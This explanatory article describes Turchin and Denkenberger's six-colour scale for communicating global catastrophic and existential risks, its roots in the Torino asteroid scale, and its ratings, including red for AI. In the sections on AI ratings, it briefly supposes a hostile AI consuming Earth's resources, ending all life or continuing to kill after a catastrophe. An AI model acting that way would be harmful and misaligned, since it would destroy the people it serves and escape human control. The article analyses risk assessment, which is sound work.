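# Turchin and Denkenberger's colour scale for global catastrophic and existential risks

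## Why the scale was proposed, and the asteroid scale behind it

Global catastrophic risks are dangers, such as nuclear war or a large asteroid impact, that could kill a large share of humanity. The worst could end the species. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) proposed a scale of six colours, from white to purple, for telling people how serious each danger is. They based it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worried to be about a particular asteroid or comet. A danger's colour mainly reflects its chance of causing human extinction within 100 years, and each colour goes with a level of preventive effort.

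Alexey Turchin worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow. David Denkenberger worked at Tennessee State University, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. The preprint of their paper on the colour scale dates from December 2017, and the peer-reviewed version came out on 10 January 2018 in a special issue of *Futures*. Many of the papers in that issue began as talks at a 2016 conference on catastrophic risk in Cambridge. In the issue's introduction, *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) contrast the colour scale with another paper in the issue, which sorts risks by the systems they would break and the ways they would spread. They see that paper's scheme as a tool for studying risks, whereas the colour scale is meant to explain risks to policymakers and so leaves out most of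 the detail.

### Kinds of catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a billion people, or about a tenth of humanity. The two figures don't quite match, since a tenth of the 2017 population was about 750 million. They take the threshold from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation. ScienceAlert quotes the foundation's 2016 wording as roughly a tenth of the world's population "or a comparable impact", without the figure of a billion. On its current page, *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*, the foundation doubts that a precise cut-off is possible or even meaningful, so the threshold is best read as a convention.

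Civilisation collapse is worse. Population falls drastically, and the surviving groups lose contact with one another and have to rebuild society without much of the old knowledge and technology. Turchin and Denkenberger cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that about 100 people could be enough for the species to survive, so a collapse could be very severe without causing extinction. In human extinction, everyone dies and no later generations exist, not even people who live on through technology, for instance as emulations of human brains running on computers.

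Existential risk, the broader and more familiar term, covers anything that could end humanity or drastically reduce its potential, so a catastrophe can be existential without killing everybody. Turchin and Denkenberger think this definition makes existential risks unmeasurable, because nobody can say what humanity's potential is. They note that one could argue ageing is among the greatest losses of potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, also finds the phrase "desirable future potential" open to interpretation.

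Turchin and Denkenberger therefore make human extinction the reference point and relate every other catastrophe to it. Smaller catastrophes matter partly because they might lead to extinction. After civilisation collapses, the easily mined fuels and minerals may already be gone, and a natural disaster can more easily wipe out a small population. Larger catastrophes, such as the end of all life on Earth, include human extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention futures of vast and lasting suffering, but mostly leave them aside.

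Extinction is a sensible measure, but it has a drawback. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, agrees that a definition in terms of extinction alone is useful, but argues that it misses cases that matter just as much. A totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world and keep most future people miserable without killing off the species. She therefore uses extinction as a benchmark of badness, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She notes that this only picks out terrible events if premature extinction is itself terrible, which some ethical views deny. Turchin and Denkenberger instead relate catastrophes to extinction by cause and size, so a stable world dictatorship that never endangered the species would have no obvious place in their scheme.

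### The case against bare probabilities

People who warn about extinction often give a probability. In a post about their paper, *[Paper] Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of the claim that nuclear war has a 10% chance of exterminating humanity. They think such claims can mislead people or provoke reasonable scepticism.

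Turchin and Denkenberger proposed the scale partly because the probability of human extinction is hard to define and estimate. On the frequentist view, a probability is the rate at which something happens over many trials, but humanity can go extinct only once. The historical record also makes such events look rarer than they are, because nobody survives to record the extinction of their own species. This bias is called the anthropic shadow. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that philosophers can partly overcome these problems, but think the solutions don't suit a message to the public.

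This is probably their weakest argument. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a reissue of a 2020 article, point out that researchers on existential risk mostly use the Bayesian notion of probability, as a degree of belief that people can defend with reasons and update on evidence. One-off events pose no special difficulty on that view. An asteroid impact is also a one-off event, since a given rock either hits the Earth on a given date or doesn't, yet astronomers still calculate a probability from the range of orbits that fit their observations. They have a good model, which forecasters of AI or synthetic biology lack.

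The argument from scarce data is much stronger. Even for asteroids, the uncertainty can be large. Turchin and Denkenberger cite an estimate, with 90% confidence, that an impact killing at least 10,000 people in the contiguous United States happens between once in 1,900 years and once in 520,000 years. For new technologies there is little beyond expert opinion, and the experts contradict each other. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore distrust figures like the 19% chance of extinction this century from a 2008 survey, which looks far more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. Beard and colleagues describe two sets of researchers who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

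A policymaker needs to know when a danger is likely to arrive as well as its total probability. A single annual figure cannot describe the risk from a fast-developing technology, because that risk grows from year to year. Risks also affect one another. The chance that one danger causes extinction depends on whether another causes it first or leaves the world too weak to cope.

Finally, a risk's probability is not enough to determine its priority. The Sun will almost certainly become a red giant, but this is billions of years away and no reason to spend money now. The probability of a nuclear war doesn't show whether the war would be a regional disaster or the end of humanity. A probability alone also doesn't show how preventable a risk is, or whether the person who estimated it assumed that somebody would try to prevent it.

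These objections to using a probability alone are compatible with estimating one. Beard and colleagues argue that people need to quantify risk, however badly they can do it at present, to set priorities and trade one risk off against another.

### Wide bands over a fixed century

Turchin and Denkenberger still use probability, but they suggest estimating the chance of extinction only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The estimate always covers the next 100 years, which they think is as far ahead as meaningful forecasts can reach. Most of their probability bands span a factor of 100. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, takes a similar approach. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord offers his estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

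Wide probability bands reduce false precision. They help less when experts disagree as much as the influenza researchers did, because seven orders of magnitude would span more than three bands of this width. The bands also don't account for urgency, preventability or interaction, so Turchin and Denkenberger let experts use their judgement to move a risk to a higher or lower colour. If nobody knows the probability, experts may choose a colour without it.

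Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that blurring the probabilities loses little, because the right response rarely depends on the exact figure. Their example is an asteroid, for which they say a 5% and a 25% chance of impact would require nearly the same action. The thresholds of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which countries coordinate their plans for deflecting asteroids, only partly support this. Under SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), a chance above 1% triggers public warnings and, for objects over 50 metres across that could hit within 50 years, planning for a space mission. Preparations on the ground begin only above 10%, for objects over 20 metres across that could hit within 20 years. For a large asteroid that could hit in 15 years, either chance would therefore trigger warnings and mission planning,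 but only the 25% chance would trigger preparations on the ground. The argument also fits badly with Turchin and Denkenberger's own scale, where 5% is orange and 25% is red, and the two colours call for quite different levels of effort.

Some asteroid specialists share Turchin and Denkenberger's general worry, even though the specialists have far better probabilities to work with. Landis and Spahr's *Communications Guidelines* (2015) reports that a 2014 workshop of the International Asteroid Warning Network recommended developing a new, "non-probabilistic" scale for impact hazards.

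### How the Torino scale works

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, developed the Torino scale in the 1990s. According to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*, Binzel wanted to avoid a repeat of March 1998, when the *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye" about the asteroid 1997 XF11. A workshop in Turin adopted the scale in June 1999, and the International Astronomical Union endorsed it the next month.

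Each predicted close encounter gets a whole number from 0 to 10. NASA groups the numbers into five colour zones:

| Zone | Levels | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0 | Effectively no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| Green | 1 | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| Yellow | 2–4 | Astronomers should pay attention; at levels 3 and 4 the chance of a collision is at least 1% |
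| Orange | 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation or global catastrophe |
| Red | 8–10 | A certain collision, with local, regional or global effects |

Two quantities determine the number: the probability of impact and the energy the impact would release. At the low end of the scale they trade off along diagonal lines. If *E* is the energy in megatons of TNT and *p* is the probability, the line between levels 0 and 1 is

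(log₁₀*E* + 1)/3 + (log₁₀*p* + 2)/2 = 0

for energies of at least one megaton; anything smaller gets a 0 regardless. Along this line, a thousandfold increase in energy makes up for a hundredfold drop in probability. A 1-megaton object reaches level 1 when its chance of impact passes about 0.2%, and a 1,000-megaton object when its chance passes about 0.002%. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, note that this plays down very large impacts compared with simply multiplying probability by energy.

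The score does not depend on the time left before impact, so an object due in 90 days gets the same number as one due in 90 years. The scale does not apply beyond a century. Binzel knew that leaving out the timing was a limitation, and in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) recommended that astronomers always report the date with the number. Chesley and colleagues also criticize the sharp boundaries between levels, which can separate two nearly identical cases. But they think the same simplicity makes the scale good for a wide audience. They built a second, continuous scale for specialists and left the Torino scale for public use.

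### What the authors kept and changed

Turchin and Denkenberger kept the Torino scale's colours, its small number of levels and the idea that a level should suggest a response. They also kept its combination of probability and size, although they describe this confusingly. They write that the scale "only measures the energy of impact", and a few lines later that it connects size with probability. NASA's page confirms the later description. Perhaps their first statement meant only that the scale works for comets as well as asteroids.

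Turchin and Denkenberger also misdescribe the Torino scale's probability intervals. This error matters more than the first because they use it to justify the width of their own bands. They say the scale has five intervals, each two orders of magnitude from the next. In fact, levels 3 and 4 both start at a 1% chance and differ in how much destruction they involve, and all three red levels are certain collisions. The Torino scale is therefore not a precedent for wide bands, though they may still be a good idea.

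Turchin and Denkenberger's biggest change was to rate a whole class of event, such as the total danger from all asteroids, known and unknown. Astronomers using the asteroid scale rate one object on one date, and further observations usually settle the matter. The asteroid 2024 YR4, for instance, reached level 3 before astronomers ruled out an impact with the Earth. Observations can't settle a rating for AI or engineered pandemics in this way, so it depends much more on the judgement of whoever assigns it.

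Turchin and Denkenberger's scale also takes urgency into account. Purple, which has no counterpart on the Torino scale, is for catastrophes that have begun or could begin at any moment, and a danger that needs action within about five years may move up one colour. The colours that the two scales share also differ in meaning. Red on the Torino scale means that a collision is certain, while on the new scale it starts at a 10% chance of extinction.

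### Who should use it

Turchin and Denkenberger intend the scale for the public, policymakers and experts. They compare its use by the public to that of the Saffir-Simpson scale, which sorts hurricanes by wind speed into five categories of expected damage and so helps people decide whether to evacuate. Because people can't evacuate from human extinction, Turchin and Denkenberger want them to use the colours to choose which prevention projects to donate to and which politicians to vote for.

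The scale is meant to help policymakers compare very different dangers. Turchin and Denkenberger believe that governments worry too much about smaller risks such as asteroids and too little about larger ones such as AI. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this and give no data of their own. A group of experts would pool their knowledge and announce a colour for each risk, such as red for AI and green for asteroids.

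Experts in different fields would use the colours as a shared basis for discussion. A volcanologist and a computer scientist who disagreed about a rating would have to explain their views on probability, preventability, cost and margins of error in terms the other could follow. This is the most ambitious intended use, because asteroid specialists found the asteroid scale's five colours and eleven levels too crude for their own work.

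## How a risk gets its colour

Turchin and Denkenberger set out the scale in a table, with a short meaning and an example for each colour.

| Colour | Meaning | Preventive effort | Example | Chance of extinction in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | Theoretical risk | Nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant | Below 0.00001% |
| Green | Small risk that calls for observation | Minor tax incentives and deployment programmes | An asteroid like the one linked to the dinosaurs' extinction | 0.00001–0.001% |
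| Yellow | Medium risk that calls for some prevention | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax, and major public investment | A supervolcanic eruption big enough to cause extinction | 0.001–0.1% |
| Orange | Serious risk that calls for large prevention efforts | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | A full-scale nuclear war that causes extinction | 0.1–10% |
| Red | High risk | Rationing, population control and sweeping regulation | The AI control problem (keeping advanced AI under human control) | 10–100% |
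| Purple | Immediate and extreme risk | A war footing, with the whole economy organised around reducing the risk | A world war about to begin, as in the Cuban missile crisis | "Imminent" |

The colours' verbal descriptions are less precise than their numbers. Turchin and Denkenberger describe orange as a serious risk of "global catastrophe" and red as a high risk of existential catastrophe, although both probability ranges measure the chance of extinction.

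Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that people could use the examples instead of the colours, for instance by saying that a danger is about as serious as asteroids. They therefore want examples with fairly well-known probabilities, such as asteroids. AI doesn't qualify, because they call its probability very uncertain.

### Bands and recurrence intervals

For natural hazards, scientists often estimate how frequently an event happens rather than its chance in a given century. The conversion is simple:

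recurrence interval = 100 years / probability per century

The yellow band runs from once in 10 million years (0.001%) to once in 100,000 years (0.1%). Turchin and Denkenberger give one round figure for the whole band, about once in a million years (0.01%). Their figure for green is about once in 100 million years, and for orange about once in 10,000 years.

Turchin and Denkenberger note that these intervals only make sense for natural risks, which have a background rate that new technologies lack. The division also becomes inaccurate at high probabilities. An event that happens once a century on average has only about a 63% chance of happening in any particular century, because some centuries will have two or more and others none.

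Green, yellow and orange each span a factor of 100, whereas red spans a factor of ten. Turchin and Denkenberger made red narrower to distinguish more finely among the most serious risks. If red were as wide as the others, it would start at 1%, and a 2% chance of extinction would get the same colour as a 90% chance. Orange is still very wide, so a 0.2% chance and a 9% chance both call for a Manhattan-scale project.

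### Where the action levels come from

The six levels of effort come from *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, in which Tonn and Stiefel (2014) asked what society should do if the risk of extinction turned out to be unacceptably high. Level I is doing nothing and Level VI is a war footing. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) describes their work as an evaluation of how much society should sacrifice in response to risks of different sizes. The levels on the colour scale are probably best understood as degrees of sacrifice too, because the specific measures often don't suit the danger, as with rationing and population control, which would do little to restrain an AI.

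Turchin and Denkenberger devised the match between levels and colours themselves. Tonn and Stiefel described extinction risk over 1,000 years with a lower and an upper probability. The gap between the two shows how uncertain the risk is. They then assessed which actions various patterns of these probabilities would justify under three views of what people owe to future generations.

Probabilities over 1,000 years would be hard to translate into bands for a single century. A constant 10% chance of extinction per century adds up to about 65% over 1,000 years, and a constant 50% chance to 99.9%, so most of the red band would look like near-certain extinction. The risk from a new technology isn't constant, so there is no simple conversion. A single colour also hides the gap between the lower and upper probabilities. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.01% to 20%, the risk could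 be yellow, orange or red.

White, the level for doing nothing, covers every risk below 10⁻⁷. This is hard to reconcile with Tonn's earlier paper, *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009), which used three obligations to future people to derive limits on acceptable extinction risk, all at or below 10⁻²⁰. A risk could be far above those limits and still be coloured white.

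Baum also questions whether to start from the size of a risk. He argues that in practice it is better to begin with the actions that need the least sacrifice, partly because many people care little about the far future and may see no other reason to make large sacrifices. On that approach, a measure against a green risk could be well worth taking if it needs little sacrifice, and the first steps against a red risk might be quite modest.

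### Rating a risk without a probability

Where scientists can estimate the probability of extinction, the band it falls in determines the risk's colour, subject to any adjustments. For many of the most serious risks, they can't estimate it. In their post about the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that experts should then start from how much preventive effort the risk needs. If a group of experts agrees that a risk calls for sweeping regulation, the risk is red.

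Basing the colour on the effort a risk requires becomes circular when someone uses the colour to argue for that effort. Suppose that experts rate AI red because they think it needs sweeping regulation. If a minister asks them why the regulation is necessary, the answer that AI is red explains nothing. The colour can still be a convenient way to pass on the experts' advice, but it isn't evidence that the advice is right.

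It also makes the colours harder to compare. If astronomers calculated that a comet had a 30% chance of wiping out humanity, the comet would be red, and so would a technology that a committee thought should be under strict control. The public couldn't tell from the colour that only the comet's rating came from a calculation. Experts could solve this by saying how they reached each rating, but Turchin and Denkenberger don't ask them to.

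The paper's own version of the idea is slightly different, and better. Turchin and Denkenberger say that experts can use the scale without a probability if they know other things about a risk, such as what affects its scope and severity. These are facts about the danger rather than the response, so a rating that relied on them wouldn't be circular. But they can't be enough on their own. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, is about as severe as a catastrophe can be, yet Turchin and Denkenberger rate its natural form white because it is so unlikely.

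Turchin and Denkenberger defend the approach with their argument that the right response rarely depends on the exact probability. But it still depends on the approximate probability. Experts who recommend a Manhattan-scale project must either think the chance of extinction is very roughly between 0.1% and 10%, or have some other reason for such a large project. In the first case, they already have a rough probability and could have used the probability band. So the method mostly lets experts express a rough probability without stating it, which may be useful, but they still need to have one.

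Turchin and Denkenberger also compare the approach to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best under its prior beliefs instead of choosing again after each new observation. In their account, the theory measures an event's significance by the utility of the corresponding actions, not by observable probabilities. The comparison is loose, because an updateless agent still needs probabilities even though it doesn't revise them. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility, which is an average weighted by probability. Wei Dai also uses a probability distribution over the ways the world might be in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced the theory.

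### Smaller and larger catastrophes

The bands in the colour table apply only to extinction. For other catastrophes, Turchin and Denkenberger add a matrix of size and probability. Its five columns are the destruction of all civilisations in the visible universe, the end of all life on Earth, human extinction, civilisation collapse and global catastrophe. The top row is for immediate danger, and the nine rows below it cover probabilities over the next 100 years, in factor-of-ten steps.

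Turchin and Denkenberger give the probabilities in the matrix on the assumption that nobody tries to prevent the risk and no other catastrophe happens. This removes one of the ambiguities they object to in bare probabilities. It also makes the figures hypothetical, because people already do something about many of these risks. A policymaker would want to know how much danger remains despite those efforts.

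Each risk appears in one column, even if its possible outcomes vary a lot. AI is in the column for all life on Earth, although Turchin and Denkenberger think that in the worst case it could threaten the whole universe. In the comments on their post, they explain that they wanted to rank vacuum decay as worse than a hostile AI, because a more powerful civilisation elsewhere might be able to contain the AI.

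To relate the smaller catastrophes to extinction, Turchin and Denkenberger use two conversion factors. They assume that a global catastrophe has at least a 0.01 chance of leading to extinction, and that a civilisation collapse has a 0.1 chance. They don't write out a calculation, but the obvious one is:

chance of extinction = chance of the catastrophe × conversion factor

Take an invented danger with a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe in the next 100 years. Multiplying by 0.01 gives a 0.05% chance of extinction, which is yellow. If the danger instead had a 5% chance of causing civilisation collapse, the result would be 0.5%, which is orange. Dividing each band by the conversion factors gives the equivalent probabilities for all the colours except purple:

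| Colour | Human extinction | Civilisation collapse | Global catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | Below 0.00001% | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.001% |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | 0.0001–0.01% | 0.001–0.1% |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | 0.01–1% | 0.1–10% |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | 1–100% | 10–100% |
| Red | 10–100% | Only if certain | Never |

A likely small catastrophe can therefore get the same colour as an unlikely large one, much as on the Torino scale's diagonal lines. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that such lines have problems, citing the risk analyst L. A. Cox. Strangely, an event certain to kill a billion people this century would only be orange in the table, unless experts chose a factor well above the minimum of 0.01 or adjusted the colour for some other reason.

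Turchin and Denkenberger's second reason for extending the scale is that, they say, the public and policymakers will react to a global catastrophe with survivors much as they would to extinction, because both threaten people's own lives and call for similar prevention. If that is the right basis for a colour, a 5% chance of a global catastrophe should be orange, like a 5% chance of extinction, rather than yellow. They don't say how to weigh this reason against the conversion factors.

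The factors are guesses. Turchin and Denkenberger support them by pointing out that one catastrophe can set off another or coincide with it, and that some risks have a small chance of turning out far worse than expected. After a collapse, an unstable climate, a new endemic disease or a loss of social trust could prevent recovery. But the only probability they cite is much lower. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, estimated the chance that nobody would survive a scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. This is 100 to 1,000 times lower than their 0.01, and would make the invented 5% danger green instead of yellow. Oman may not have counted later disasters that could kill the survivors, but Turchin and Denkenberger give no calculation to explain such a large difference.

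### Urgency

Turchin and Denkenberger raise a risk's colour for urgency based on when people need to act, not when the catastrophe would happen. Extreme global warming, for example, might come only at the end of the century, but cutting emissions now would make it less severe.

Besides purple and the one-colour rise for dangers that need action within about five years, Turchin and Denkenberger single out the next two to three decades, when people may expect to suffer from the catastrophe themselves. They don't change a risk's colour for falling within this period.

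Going up by one colour is a big adjustment because most of the bands are wide. A 0.05% chance of extinction that needs action within five years would get the same colour as a less urgent 5% chance. It's also unclear what should happen to a red risk that needs action within five years, because Turchin and Denkenberger reserve the next colour, purple, for dangers that are already here.

Turchin and Denkenberger warn against raising the colours of near-term risks too much. Smaller, more urgent problems will always exist, and people who concentrate on them may neglect the longer-term risk of extinction. But they allow purple for an immediate global catastrophe that falls short of extinction. They argue that a short burst of overwhelming effort, as in the Cuban missile crisis or the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, needn't get in the way of long-term work. Urgency can therefore outweigh size. For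 example, a pandemic about to kill a billion people would be orange if experts used the minimum conversion factor, but purple under the timing rule.

### What is left to practice

Turchin and Denkenberger reserve purple for extreme urgency and extend the scale to other sizes of catastrophe. Otherwise, they deliberately set few restrictions on how experts adjust a colour. They expect people to work out, by using the scale, how much a risk's preventability or its connections with other risks should count.

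It is unclear even whether preventability should raise or lower a risk's colour. An easily preventable danger might deserve a lower colour because it is less alarming, or a higher one because effort spent on it does more good. When they explain why natural vacuum decay is white, Turchin and Denkenberger add that nobody could prevent it, so they may think that unpreventable risks belong lower on the scale. They also don't say who should be in the expert group or how its members should settle a disagreement. Two groups could follow all the published rules, agree on a risk's probability and still choose different colours.

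Turchin and Denkenberger expect to revise the rules as people use the scale. They suggest that future work could include formal measures of how neglected a risk is and how much extra effort would help, as well as a separate scale for rating interventions.

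## How the scale rates AI and other risks

Turchin and Denkenberger rated 13 dangers. AI is the only red one, and none is purple at present. Nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and a large shortfall in food production are orange. Supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and global warming are yellow. Asteroids, gamma-ray bursts and accidents at particle accelerators are green, while natural vacuum decay and the Sun's growth into a red giant are white. The total danger from all causes is red.

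The table gives the figures behind nine of these ratings. Probabilities are for the next 100 years unless marked otherwise.

| Danger | Colour | Probability in the text | Place in the size and probability matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid impact | Green | 0.01% for a global catastrophe, 0.0001% for extinction | Civilisation collapse, 0.001–0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Yellow | About 0.1% for an eruption | Civilisation collapse, 0.01–0.1% |
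| Natural pandemic | Yellow | 10% for one that kills a tenth of humanity | Global catastrophe, 1–10% |
| Global warming | Yellow | About 1% for a billion deaths | Global catastrophe, 0.1–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Orange | 0.02–7% a year for an accidental US–Russian war; about 10% a century for one that ends civilisation | Civilisation collapse, 1–10% |
| 10% shortfall in world food production | Orange | About 1% a year | Global catastrophe, 10–100% |
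| Synthetic biology | Orange | None | Human extinction, 1–10% |
| Nanotechnology | Orange | 1% for extinction | All life on Earth, 0.1–1% |
| AI | Red | None | All life on Earth, 1–10% |

The main danger from nanotechnology is self-replicating machines that run out of control. For synthetic biology, it is the simultaneous release of many engineered viruses, perhaps hundreds.

### Recalculating the colours

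Turchin and Denkenberger don't show how they got from these figures to the colours. The calculations below are a reconstruction, using their conversion factors of 0.01 for a global catastrophe and 0.1 for civilisation collapse. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, its chance of happening in a century is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

Estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war range from 0.02% to 7%, or from about 2% to 99.9% over a century. If every such war ended civilisation, multiplying these century figures by 0.1 would give a chance of extinction between 0.2% and just under 10%, all of which is orange. The wide band works as intended here, because a 350-fold disagreement about the annual risk does not change the colour.

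The food shortfall has a 63% chance of happening in a century, and multiplying that by 0.01 gives 0.6%, which is also orange. This assumes that every such shortfall would kill a tenth of humanity, but Turchin and Denkenberger say only that it could. If fewer than about one in ten shortfalls killed that many people, the risk would be yellow.

A 10% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, multiplied by 0.01, gives 0.1%, which is on the border between yellow and orange. Turchin and Denkenberger chose yellow, although they mention that bird flu could cause civilisation to collapse if it started spreading from person to person. Asteroids are well inside green, because the 0.01% chance of a global catastrophe, multiplied by 0.01, gives 0.0001%, the same as their direct estimate for extinction.

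The scale rates global warming yellow, at 0.01%, but the 1% this figure starts from depends on what counts as a catastrophe. When Turchin and Denkenberger posted their ratings on a forum, a reader objected that some kind of global warming seems likely to be a problem this century, and suggested separate entries for severe and moderate warming. Turchin agreed that there are two kinds. He thought people underestimate runaway warming, though scientists have published little to support the idea. He accepted that 2–6°C of warming could cause a very large number of deaths in total, but said a global catastrophe should probably be more like a single event, since otherwise cancer would count as one too.

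That test is hard to reconcile with the paper, where the billion deaths come from heatwaves, crop failures, migration and conflict, presumably over decades. A time limit would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, requires a catastrophe to kill over a tenth of humanity within five years.

The orange rating for nuclear war is much more sensitive to the conversion factor than to the chance of war. If the 0.1 factor is replaced with Luke Oman's estimate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a 10% chance of nuclear war gives a 0.0001–0.001% chance of extinction. Nuclear war would then be green, like asteroids, or at most on the border with yellow. Even if war were almost certain, the rating would be no higher than yellow.

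Forecasters' estimates are between the two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the discussion under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100 (yellow), and the experts' figure was 0.55% (orange). The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance (yellow), whereas Turchin and Denkenberger rate synthetic biology orange.

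Turchin and Denkenberger rate particle accelerators green, although the estimated probabilities alone would make them white. They put the current chance that an accelerator triggers vacuum decay far below 10⁻⁸, and cite an estimate of less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ for other accidents at one facility, such as the creation of a black hole. They chose green because future accelerators will be more powerful and because vacuum decay would also destroy any other civilisations in the universe.

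### Why AI is red

In the matrix, AI has a 1–10% chance of destroying all life on Earth. That probability falls in the orange band, and synthetic biology, which has the same probability, is rated orange. AI's red rating therefore needs some other justification.

Turchin and Denkenberger give two reasons for rating AI red: people widely recognise it as the most serious existential risk, and its probability is so uncertain that experts could simply agree on the colour. The first reason appeals to expert opinion, which was divided then and still is. The second fits poorly with their matrix, where they give AI a probability.

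Scope is a better reason. Turchin and Denkenberger give no conversion factor for catastrophes larger than extinction, but they treat the step from civilisation collapse to extinction as a factor of ten. If each further step is also a factor of ten, a 1–10% chance of losing all life on Earth would count as a 10–100% chance of extinction, which is red. Nanotechnology would stay orange and accelerator accidents would become green, as in the published ratings. The exception is natural vacuum decay, which is rated white although this rule could put it as high as green, perhaps because nobody could prevent it. The rule is a guess at their reasoning, but it fits the ratings quite well.

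AI's colour also rests on a value judgement. Turchin and Denkenberger think the end of all life would be worse than human extinction because more species would die and no other civilisation could ever arise on Earth. Someone who cares mostly about humans and their descendants might not think it would be ten times worse, and would then rate AI orange.

How much AI would destroy is also disputed. An early version of the picture in the forum post mistakenly showed AI in the column for human extinction. A reader pointed out that an AI could use up all the resources on Earth for some task and then run out of energy, leaving nothing alive. Turchin corrected the picture, which matters a lot under the factor-of-ten rule because AI would be orange in the human extinction column. The reader also suggested that AI might destroy every civilisation in the visible universe, if only because humanity might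 be the only one. Turchin replied that a hostile AI would kill young and potential civilisations but not mature ones, which would have their own AI.

Urgency couldn't justify the red rating in 2018, when Turchin and Denkenberger expected human-level AI in the next two to three decades, but it might now. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports the views of 59 people at a summit on existential risk. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that, by 2033, AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. If safeguards have to be in place before then, people need to act within about five years, which can move a risk from orange to red under the timing rule.

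Turchin and Denkenberger say AI would be purple if people could be sure that strong AI will appear within 100 years and will probably be harmful. This is a strange condition, because purple is meant for immediate dangers and strong AI could meet it while still 80 years away. AI researchers also don't generally think the condition has been met. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 68% of the researchers they surveyed thought good long-run outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones.

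The red rating for the total risk depends largely on AI. Turchin and Denkenberger justify the rating by pointing to the growing number of dangers, the falling cost of destructive technology, the world's political divisions and the lack of government attention. They conclude that a global catastrophe will most likely happen this century. But under the 0.01 factor, even a global catastrophe that was certain to happen would only be orange. Combining all the dangers in the matrix gives a chance of extinction between about 2% and 21%, most of it from AI and synthetic biology. The total is red only if those two add up to roughly 7–10% or more. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put total extinction risk by 2100 at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%, both of which are orange.

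### Current estimates for AI

Since 2018, researchers have asked many more people about AI and extinction. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in October 2023 and used three versions of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 AI models answered one of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's latest figures come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026.

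| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Median | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Orange |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Orange |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Orange, or the border with red |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | Red |
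| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Yellow, or the border with orange, using the 0.01 factor |
| Language models, November 2026 | Same as one of the 2023 questions, with no time limit | 10% | Border of orange and red |

The estimates aren't directly comparable. Disempowerment could leave people alive, so the figures that include it overstate the chance of extinction. One of the safety leaders put extinction alone below 10%. The choice of average also matters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 2023 survey's mean for the next 100 years as 14.4%, which is red. A few very high answers can raise a mean a lot, and Turchin and Denkenberger don't say which average to use. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of the researchers gave a probability above 10%, so they split almost evenly on whether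 AI is red.

The 0.01 factor also fits the 2026 panel poorly. It makes some sense for a war or famine that ends and leaves survivors, but a hostile AI that had killed a billion people might well keep killing. If most such catastrophes ended in extinction, the panel's figures would be orange, and the figure for rapid progress would reach the border with red.

The language models' answers varied far less than people's do. The middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers. Kauk doesn't treat this as independent evidence. The models' answers probably repeat what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters.

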